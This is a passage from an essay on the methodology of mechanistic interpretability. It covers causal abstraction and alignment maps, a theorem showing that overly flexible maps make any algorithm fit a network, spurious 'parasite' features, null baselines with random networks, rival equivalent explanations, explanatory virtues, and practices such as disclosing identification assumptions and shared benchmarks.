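*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version, does so by assigning each variable of the algorithm its own set of neurons. The sets don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. With an alignment map, the sets contain latent variables instead of neurons.

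In practice, researchers find the map with distributed alignment search (DAS). They then measure interchange-intervention accuracy on swaps they did not use in the search, taking the network's highest-scoring output as its answer.

The test can rule out an algorithm. Another way to get (a + b) × c is to find a × c and b × c and add them. Our network can't be doing this. The inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) both give hidden units of 7 and −1, so under any alignment map, setting a × c to 3 must give the same output for both. But the second algorithm outputs 3 + 8 = 11 for the first input and 3 + 4 = 7 for the second.

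### The theorem

Now give the network a third hidden unit that records a and has no effect on the output. The network works out its answer exactly as before, yet there is now an alignment map under which it implements the second algorithm too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If the map can be as complex as we like, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

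- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

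The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they could take on some input, as researchers normally do. Its conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding, and they cite evidence that language models come close to meeting the third.

In the three-unit network, the proof's alignment map gives every input its own code number and writes that code into each latent variable. Any one latent variable then identifies the whole input, so we can interpret it as the value of a × c for that input, or as anything else we could calculate from the input.

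Swapping one latent variable produces a mixture of two codes that no single input produces. We can map this mixture to any unused hidden state, so we choose one that makes the network output what the algorithm would output after the swap, which is 11 in our example. One such state is h₁ = 12, h₂ = 10, with the third unit at one half, a value that no input gives it. There are only countably many mixtures, but the third unit can take uncountably many values between whole numbers, so we can give each mixture its own hidden state and keep the map reversible. In a deeper network, we repeat the construction layer by layer.

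The map therefore contains a table of the algorithm's answers to every possible swap, and the network only has to turn the chosen hidden state into the matching output. Fish's students had similar freedom when they read a list of surnames as a religious poem, though nobody had proved that they would always succeed.

### Random networks that pass

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They compared maps that use single neurons as they are, linear maps that rotate the space of activations, and non-linear maps made of reversible neural networks.

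The first task was to compare two pairs of items and say whether the pairs were of the same type, either both matched or both mismatched. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. With linear maps, its interchange-intervention accuracy was much lower in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the two checks take place early on. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the checks take place. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights.

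The experiments on the indirect object task tested an algorithm with a single variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random model can't identify the indirect object on its own, so the correct answers must come from the learned map.

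In the largest of these models, simple maps became more accurate with training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own. Training therefore seems to create something that simple maps can find. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but they say they can't justify the inference formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves.

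The dilemma in the paper's title is about which maps to allow. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores in another way. If we allow any map, the test is meaningless, and we have no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. According to Sutter and colleagues, that debate was never settled.

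For one algorithm, which copies the first of the four items and does everything else in one step, every map's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The network had kept the information, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but scored below 55 per cent on its full training set of 1.28 million. The most likely reason is that the map was too small to store the table it needed. A failed search for a map is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't implement an algorithm.

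### Putnam, Searle and the wall

Philosophers faced this problem before there were language models. On one early account, a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is too easy to satisfy. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states, and if we label these with the successive steps of some program, the rock counts as running that program. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which would count as running the word processor WordStar if we described its molecules in a suitable way.

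Geiger and colleagues describe an influential reply by David Chalmers. He requires the computation's states to have parts that correspond to parts of the system, and the causal relations among the parts to match, including what would have happened if the system had been in a different state. We can't learn from the labels on the rock what it would have done if somebody had typed a different letter.

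Geiger and colleagues see the theorem on alignment maps as an even stronger triviality argument, because this reply doesn't answer it. The contrived maps assign separate parts of the network to separate variables, and the network responds to every permitted swap as the algorithm does. But the theorem applies to fewer things than Putnam's argument does. It doesn't cover a rock, for example, because a rock doesn't solve the task and so fails at least one of the five conditions.

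### Does an explanation have to predict?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence that a network can implement an algorithm even when only a contrived map connects the two, because anyone who has the map can control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just understand the behaviour we have already recorded. Most tasks have no complete list of cases.

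They illustrate this with two small circuits for the task with two pairs. The first circuit checks whether each pair match and then compares the results. The second computes the final answer directly from all four items, and also records whether the first pair match but doesn't use that record. It has no variable for the second pair, but a simple reversible map can construct one, because the final answer and the record of the first pair together determine whether the second pair match. Under this map, the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm.

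Geiger and colleagues think most people would hesitate to explain a child's success this way. Suppose a child does the task with two shapes and two smiling or frowning faces. If she checks each pair separately, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also manage two shapes and two arrows. If she goes straight from shapes and faces to an answer, we have no reason to expect this. On their view, an explanation is good when it makes such predictions correctly. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

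An experiment in an appendix to Sutter and colleagues' paper gives this reply some support. In the original experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When the researchers tested the maps on new names, they could no longer find one that worked for the random model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did fairly well.

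Using prediction as the criterion has a drawback, though. The random model scored 100 per cent on new sentences, and the problem appeared only when the test used new names. A map that handles new names might still fail on new sentence patterns. Researchers therefore have to say in advance how far an explanation should extend, and Geiger and colleagues admit that people often have only a vague idea of what a task includes.

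Failure on new inputs is also hard to interpret. Sutter and colleagues repeated their experiment on five training runs of the same model. In one run, the model learned the task but they found no good alignment, and they suspect they trained the map badly. A researcher who saw only that run might have rejected a correct explanation.

An explanation should predict a network's mistakes as well as its successes. If a network has memorised a table, the correct explanation implies that the network will fail on inputs outside the table. The usual accuracy measure gives higher scores for agreement with an algorithm that is always right, so it would give a lower score to a correct explanation of a network that makes mistakes.

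The hardest problem is telling apart rival algorithms for one trained network. Adding first and multiplying first give the same output for every input, so we can't distinguish them without intervening on the network. We would have to learn a map for each algorithm and see which map still worked for swaps between new inputs. The experiment with new names compared a trained network with a random one, but it tested only one algorithm. It shows that testing generalisation can detect a network that does nothing relevant, but it doesn't show that such a test can identify which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

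Geiger and colleagues also write that reversible networks could not learn the contrived maps, which would make the theorem less worrying in practice. This is true only of the algorithm that copies the first item. Reversible networks learned the maps for the other algorithms very well, including the one for indirect objects.

### Are linear maps special?

The theorem's proof fails if the map must be linear, because a linear map can't hold a table of answers. That gives researchers a reason to want networks to store their variables linearly, but it isn't evidence that they do.

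Some independent evidence suggests that networks store variables linearly. A network's layers mostly start by taking weighted sums of activations, so the next layer can easily use a value that a weighted sum recovers. Geiger and colleagues list successful linear analyses of arithmetic, grammar, factual recall and game playing, and they know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. That absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the searches used linear methods. Geiger and colleagues also describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, which a linear map can't separate.

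A theory of training might eventually predict when networks store information linearly. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives exact results for simplified networks. With one smooth activation function, training ends close to where it would in a purely linear network, but with ReLU the result is very different. If this holds more widely, the case for linear maps will depend on the type of network.

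Even if a network stores its variables linearly, a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But a model may well have one direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

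A small example shows how a map can join the two. Suppose a state has a gender coordinate, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a number coordinate, which produces a plural verb when it is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so both have a number coordinate of −1. Now choose these latent variables:

u = gender

v = number − 1.5 × gender

We copy u from the woman's sentence into the man's and hold v fixed. Gender rises by 2, so number has to rise by 3, from −1 to 2, and the verb becomes plural. Swapping in the other direction lowers number to −4, and the verb stays singular. Gender has no influence on the verb in the model, but both results fit the absurd rule because the factor of 1.5 in the map makes number change along with gender.

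Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always produce one if the model has two suitable directions and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. A pure rotation, the usual choice in DAS, is more limited. In the example, it could raise number by at most half the gap in gender, from −1 to 0, which isn't quite enough. They also prove a similar theorem for rotations, but under stricter conditions.

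They found the effect in real models using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. In Pythia-1b, this made the verb depend on the subject's gender. A more worrying case is addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Other researchers had suggested that such a model might store whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. If so, copying this variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the rotation and linear map together, they found a variable that worked this way, where rotations alone had failed.

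Nobody would propose the gender rule, but a researcher might well have published the carry variable as a finding. Two checks count against it. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the model's state around the plane that the map had found, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. In a similar plot for subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. When they removed the plane, the model still got 98.8 per cent of the sums right. They acknowledge that other components might have made up for the loss, but they could also use the carry information to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would require.

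They know of no earlier work that used this type of map, so published results from DAS may not have this fault. Restricting maps to rotations makes spurious results harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists encountered a cruder version of this problem in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to track the people's emotions. The analysis had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the fact that some would look significant by chance.

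*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar findings about neural networks. Almost every popular method, including probes, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, has produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own example, a probe uses the activations of a randomised language model to predict, better than chance, whether a film review is positive. The model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words of the review.

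The simplest remedy is a null baseline. Researchers apply the same method to many networks with the same design but random weights, and ask how often these score as well as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means the trained network's score would be unlikely if training had made no difference. The paper applies this test to probes, using 20 random networks each time. For film reviews, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. For the locations of places, the last layers clearly did.

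The result for film reviews is less damning than it looks, because the test used only 20 random networks. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random network matched the trained model, p would rise to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, so a larger set of random networks might have confirmed it there.

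The paper regards this baseline as a very low bar and proposes that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates. They would first specify the questions an explanation has to answer about the network and how often each comes up, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error, D. An explanation's total error is then

error = average over questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

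The best explanation is the one with the smallest error, and the problem is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that error. If several do, researchers should report all of them. The theorem on alignment maps describes an extreme case, where so many maps are allowed that every algorithm for the task has zero error. Allowing only linear maps reduces the number of candidates, and using new names makes the test harder. Either change may rule out some explanations, but neither guarantees that a remaining explanation describes how the network works.

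A null baseline can also mislead if it is too easy to beat. In the original experiment on indirect objects, a random model scored 100 per cent, so the same score for a trained model would not be evidence. With new names, the trained model clearly beat the random one. But a comparison with random networks would probably not expose a parasite feature, because a model needs training to acquire a direction that controls its verbs. A better comparison for such cases, suggested by the gender rule, is to fit the same kind of map to the same trained network twice, once for the algorithm researchers believe in and once for a rule that the network certainly doesn't follow. If both score equally well, the first score is not evidence for the algorithm.

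## Does accumulation require a single correct explanation?

Two explanations of the same network may both beat a null baseline and hold up on new inputs. Some researchers would keep testing until only one was left. Others would look for what the two have in common, use whichever worked, or conclude that the explanations answer different questions.

Méloux and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers mostly take for granted that a behaviour has a single explanation. They link this assumption to psychological research on people's desire for a definite conclusion. But a preference for one explanation isn't evidence that only one exists, so the assumption needs an argument.

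### One mechanism per network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of how it gets from inputs to outputs using the structures it has learned. They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for believing scientific theories. Putnam argued that theories predict new phenomena so successfully that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this reasoning to networks, which do well on inputs that were not in their training data. They argue that this would be a miracle if the networks' internal states corresponded to nothing in the world, so there must be something inside the networks to find. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations in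 every layer and the effects of intervening on them, it would be a miracle if that explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

At most, this argument shows that a successful explanation is roughly right, not that only one explanation can be. The second step is also weaker when researchers can manufacture success. With a flexible enough alignment map, a wrong algorithm passes every swap without any miracle.

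A simpler argument for a single mechanism is that a network has one set of weights and does one calculation for each input. The weekday network either passes through a state for Wednesday between Tuesday and Friday or it doesn't. If two explanations disagree about this, at least one is wrong, and a good experiment should show which.

Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment in neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. One side might sustain this activity alone, both sides might hold a copy, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. They concluded that either side can sustain the activity and restore it in the other. This explanation combines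 parts of the original hypotheses.

If there is one mechanism, progress means ruling out some of the remaining explanations with each new test. This view would be weakened if incompatible explanations still agreed after every intervention anyone could devise, or if the criteria became so strict that only a full record of the calculation passed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a record always exists but is rarely illuminating. A useful explanation has to leave out details, and there is more than one way to choose which. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, and they endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". So even on their account, an explanation could be unique only once researchers have agreed how precise it should be.

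### Untested or untestable?

Philosophers of science say that a choice of theory is underdetermined when incompatible theories fit all the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats underdetermination as a feature of any inference from finite evidence, though interventions and new kinds of input can narrow the choice.

Classical mechanics provides a case in which more evidence wouldn't help. Suppose a weight of mass m hangs on a spring of stiffness k. The Lagrangian method describes the weight by its distance q from its resting position and its velocity v, and uses the quantity

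L = ½mv² − ½kq²

Of all the paths the weight could take between two positions in a given time, it takes one for which the total of L is stationary, which means that a slight change to the path makes almost no difference to the total. The Hamiltonian method describes the weight by q and its momentum p, and uses the energy

H = p²/2m + ½kq²

This means that q changes at the rate p/m and p changes at the rate −kq. Both methods imply that mass times acceleration equals −kq, so they predict the same motion. The equation p = mv translates one description into the other. Gitman and Tyutin prove in *Symmetries of dynamically equivalent theories* that the symmetries of the two formulations also match.

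No measurement of the weight could favour either method, but philosophers disagree about whether this makes them the same theory. According to *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018), some require only that two theories agree on all observations, while others also require them to have the same interpretation. W. V. Quine proposed that two formulations express one theory if they agree on observations and we can turn one into the other by reinterpreting its terms. *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) objects that this is too formal, and reserves "under-determined" for theories that agree on all observations but describe the world differently. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) lists several papers on whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are equivalent.

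*Not so Classical Mechanics* explains that different formulas can give the same paths even within the Lagrangian method. For a particle that moves freely along a line, L = v² and L = eᵛ both imply a constant velocity. Such differences can matter later, because physicists build quantum theories from classical ones, and distinct Hamiltonians can lead to different quantum theories. Two explanations that fit all the present evidence equally well may therefore not be equally good starting points for further work.

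A few rival explanations of neural networks are like the two formulations of mechanics. Some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for their XOR networks differ only in which state of a neuron they label 1, so swapping the labels translates one into another, much as Quine suggested.

Most rival explanations probably just haven't been tested enough. For example, the XOR neuron can be read as on unless both inputs are 1, or as on only when the inputs differ. An experimenter could take a run where the inputs differ and replace the neuron's activation with its activation from a run where both inputs are 0. If the output changed, the first reading would be wrong, because it implies that the neuron is on in both runs. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) describes a similar situation in physics, where the classic tests can't distinguish between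 some theories of gravity but modern ones conceivably could.

Interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to run such tests, since they can observe every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But they don't always agree on which interventions count. Makelov and colleagues and their critics agreed on most of the measurements, so more data of the same kind would not have resolved their dispute.

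### Treating interchangeable explanations as one finding

If several explanations survive every test, the finding may be what they share. Sun and Toneva (2026) formalize this idea in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Under their definitions, a network implements an interpretation if a permitted alignment map connects the two, and two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them.

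This is stricter than passing the same tests on one network. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network implemented two algorithms, but another network might implement only one of them. The two algorithms would then not be equivalent, even though they share an implementation, and anyone who had treated them as one finding would be wrong about the second network.

Two sets of implementations rarely match exactly, so Sun and Toneva measure the distance between them. They pair each implementation of one interpretation with the most similar implementation of the other, then do the same in reverse. The distance between the interpretations is the largest gap within any of these pairs.

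Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples. It compares two models, and nobody has to state an interpretation of either. First it makes a variant of one model by altering components outside the model's circuit for the task, which shouldn't affect how the model does the task. Then it checks whether the model's activations are closer to its variant's or to the other model's. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation of each gives a good approximation of the other. The algorithm makes the same comparison starting from the second model, and repeats the whole procedure n times. If s is the number of comparisons in which a model was closer to its own variant, then

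congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten repetitions give 20 comparisons. If the two models work the same way, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s is about 10 and the congruity is about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 20 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried the algorithm on a task for which they knew the right answer, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it as transformers, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Variants of the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 across the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

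They then measured congruity on the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task, while the Pythia models share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The experiment with sorting and counting partly addresses this concern, because variants of one program had different architectures. A stronger test would be to find two language models from one family that do a task differently and check that their congruity is low.

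The method also depends on choices that researchers dispute. To make a variant, a researcher has to know which components lie outside the circuit. Two researchers who started from different circuits among Chen and colleagues' nearly separate ones would alter different components and might get different results. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but their guarantee weakens as an interpretation's implementations become more varied. If the interpretation states only the inputs and outputs and we allow any alignment map, every network that does the task is an implementation, so the choice of maps matters here too.

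Hu and colleagues recommend a less formal search for whatever stays the same when conditions change. They cite evidence that language models of different sizes, and one model at different stages of training, use fairly consistent algorithms even when different components carry them out. They give a similar example from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Separate training runs can find different features that still occupy the same region of activation space.

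On this approach, researchers make progress when they can say more about what the interchangeable explanations share. That would become difficult if the shared part kept shrinking as they added explanations, until all that remained was that the network gives the right answers. The attempt to unite the Clock and the Pizza came close to this by describing both as the same map from pairs of inputs to answers.

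### Settling for prediction and control

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a scientific theory only has to predict what we can observe, so we can accept and use it without believing its claims about hidden mechanisms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* applies this view, called constructive empiricism, to sparse autoencoders, whose features may help us predict and control a model whether or not they are the model's own concepts.

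*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. The paper doesn't dismiss exploratory work or claim that all useful explanations are equally true. But its criterion alone gives no reason to choose between two equally useful rival explanations.

An example in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) shows the appeal of this view. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. After researchers found neurons that respond to both images and text, they could explain the mistake and predict how CLIP would respond to other labels. Anyone using a similar system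 to scan for weapons at an airport would need to know when a label could fool it. Two explanations that always led to the same predictions about this would be equally good for that purpose.

Nobody knows in advance which predictions they will need. The counting and lookup accounts of the weekday network predict the same outputs, so they are equally useful until somebody wants to edit the network. Suppose a firm that closes on Wednesdays wants the network to skip that day. If the network counts, an engineer could correct every sum that passes through Wednesday by changing the step that follows Tuesday, but if it uses a table, the engineer would have to change many entries.

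People who want explanations only for prediction and control see progress as more accurate predictions on new inputs and interventions with fewer side effects. Their position would look weak if equally useful explanations regularly gave different results in new applications, and if trying earlier to find out which was true would have revealed the difference.

### Several levels at once

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without supposing that only one of these is real. They can treat a neuron's firing as a single event in one mechanism, then explain it by another mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division of a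 network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. The best division may therefore depend on whether researchers want to control outputs or detect deception.

This explains why many apparent rivals are compatible, but it can't settle real conflicts, such as those between Méloux and colleagues' explanations, which address the same target at the same level.

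Researchers might also protect a failed explanation by assigning it to another level. They can guard against this by saying how the levels are related. If the weekday network adds by turning an arrow, we should be able to work out the number from the angle, and changing the angle should change the number accordingly. Evidence at one level can also correct a claim at another. Hu and colleagues mention a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. An explanation based only on the selective neurons would have been incomplete.

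Someone who accepts explanations at several levels can measure progress by how many of those levels researchers have connected. Two accounts at different levels would still conflict if they implied different results for the same intervention.

### Ranking the explanations that survive

If several explanations remain, researchers might still have reasons to prefer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect about a dozen "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of these most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is fruitful if it gives a high probability to data that nobody had when they proposed it. It is hard to vary if no small change would increase the value of

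log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was fitted to. This is meant to exclude explanations that people can keep adjusting to suit new results.

We can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of things it mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. A simple explanation may also be false. For example, counting is simpler than looking up answers in a stored table, but a network that has memorised its training examples may use a table. Simplicity is good evidence about a network only if training tends to produce simple algorithms.

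Other virtues reward explanations that connect separate observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define co-explanation as

log(probability of all the data together ÷ product of the probabilities of each item)

Suppose the weekday network answers two questions correctly. One explanation is that it had an even chance of learning the days, and would get everything right if it had and everything wrong if it hadn't. Each right answer then has a probability of ½, and so does getting both right, so the ratio is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2 and the explanation gets a positive score. An explanation that predicts both answers with certainty has a ratio of 1 and scores zero, even if both follow from a single rule. Many mechanistic explanations are of this kind, so the formula is a poor way to rank them.

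Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit research does well on accuracy but poorly on unification, because researchers tend to explain one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. They rate compact proofs highly because the method accounts for both accuracy and simplicity.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose more specific tests. They divide the network and the interpretation into matching steps, with one function that translates activations into symbols and another that translates symbols back into activations. An interpretation is valid if it satisfies four axioms for nearly all inputs:

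- After any number of steps, the network's translated state matches the interpretation's state.
- Each step of the interpretation, starting from the network's translated state, gives the network's next translated state.
- Replacing the network's first few steps with the interpretation's leaves the output unchanged.
- Replacing any single step leaves the output unchanged.

Testing each step separately isn't enough because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong for 5 per cent of inputs, the whole interpretation could be wrong for half of them.

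Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that reads a logical formula with up to five variables and decides whether any of the 32 possible assignments of true and false to the variables makes it true. The network relies on 34 neurons, which respond to formulas that particular assignments make true, and it answers yes if any of these neurons is active enough. The researchers compared two interpretations of the neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and fires if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active.

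| Interpretation | Inputs for which it gets the neurons' states wrong | Inputs for which substituting it changes the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The decision trees describe the neurons better, but the lists preserve the network's answers better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation's virtues can conflict, and suggest looking for the best available trade-offs. An explanation is discarded if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. That rule keeps both interpretations here.

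If the lists together cover all 32 assignments, the simpler interpretation always gives the correct answer. It would then differ from the network only when the network makes a mistake, which happened for 0.24 per cent of test formulas. The low figure of 0.29 per cent may therefore show only that the interpretation and the network both solve the problem. The decision trees are probably the better account of how the network solves it.

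The scores also depend on the translations. When Palumbo and colleagues used a lower activation to represent an active neuron, substituting the lists changed the answer for 13.5 per cent of inputs, and substituting the trees changed it for 24.9 per cent. They also tested the Clock account of a network that adds modulo 113. The account failed for every input when they rounded the values at the second step to one decimal place, but matched perfectly when they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. They acknowledge that this looser comparison is a weaker test of what happens inside the network.

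## Which research practices let one finding build on another?

Researchers who disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation can still agree on how to report and check explanations. Several groups have proposed practices that might help later work build on earlier findings. Experiments support some of these practices, while the main argument for others is that older fields already use them.

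### Stating what a claim assumes

Suppose ablating an attention head makes a model stop answering "Mary". To conclude that the head normally helps produce the answer, we must assume that the ablation didn't disturb the rest of the model in some other way. This is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for a measurement to support a causal claim. Economists normally state such assumptions near the start of a paper. Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should do the same in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*.

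One study examined ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' on the indirect object circuit and Makelov and colleagues' on subspace patching. A single coder recorded whether each abstract made a causal claim and gave a basis for it, whether the main text stated identification assumptions, and whether the paper included a test that could have refuted its claim. The coder also recorded whether the paper treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as enough to support the causal claim. None of the ten had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Three had a partial check that could have counted against their claim, but no paper had a full test. Five relied on a validation score without stating the assumptions behind it, three more did so to some extent, and the other two set out to criticise existing methods.

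Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. Their second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, adds little to the first. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section either, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had one. The coders also agreed only 57 per cent of the time about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

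The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and which method supports it. In the main text, authors would number their assumptions and give the evidence for each. They would also test each assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

For the indirect object paper, Lin and Liu list three assumptions. Later findings bear on all of them:

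| Assumption | Reason for doubt | What remains of the claim if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit includes every route by which the model does the task | Chen and colleagues found accurate circuits with few connections in common | These heads are enough for the task, but others may be too |
| Interfering with the model doesn't open up unused routes | Nainani and colleagues found that the isolated circuit can reach the answer by a route the full model doesn't use | The circuit's score may overstate how well it explains the intact model |
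| The gap between the two names' scores captures the behaviour | Miller and colleagues found that a circuit can match the average gap and still match many sentences poorly | The claim covers the model's average preference, not each answer |

Lin and Liu are too harsh when they say that Wang and colleagues never dealt with the problem of parallel routes. Wang and colleagues did report that other heads take over when the name movers are missing, but a numbered list would have forced them to say what this discovery meant for their main claim.

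There is no example yet of later researchers using an interpretability paper's disclosed assumptions to correct it. The best evidence that disclosure would help comes from corrections to papers that left their assumptions unstated. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This counts against the assumption that such features are the model's basic units. Earlier papers had relied on that assumption without stating it, so readers had to work out which of their conclusions were now in doubt.

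### A shared benchmark

Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven studies tested circuits in the same way. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) removes much of this variation. It fixes the models, tasks and altered prompts, and scores entries on test prompts that entrants can't see. It has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find variables inside activations.

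Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different goals, so they split it into two scores. Both use circuits of many sizes, which avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the network's connections, the scores are

performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

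with k running from 0 to 1. Suppose that at nearly every size, a method's circuits favour the right answer twice as strongly as the full model does. Their performance ratio is about 2, which looks excellent. Their distance from the model is about 1, which is as bad as if they had no effect at all. The ratio suits someone looking for components that help with the task, while the distance suits someone who wants to explain what the model does, including the parts that make it worse.

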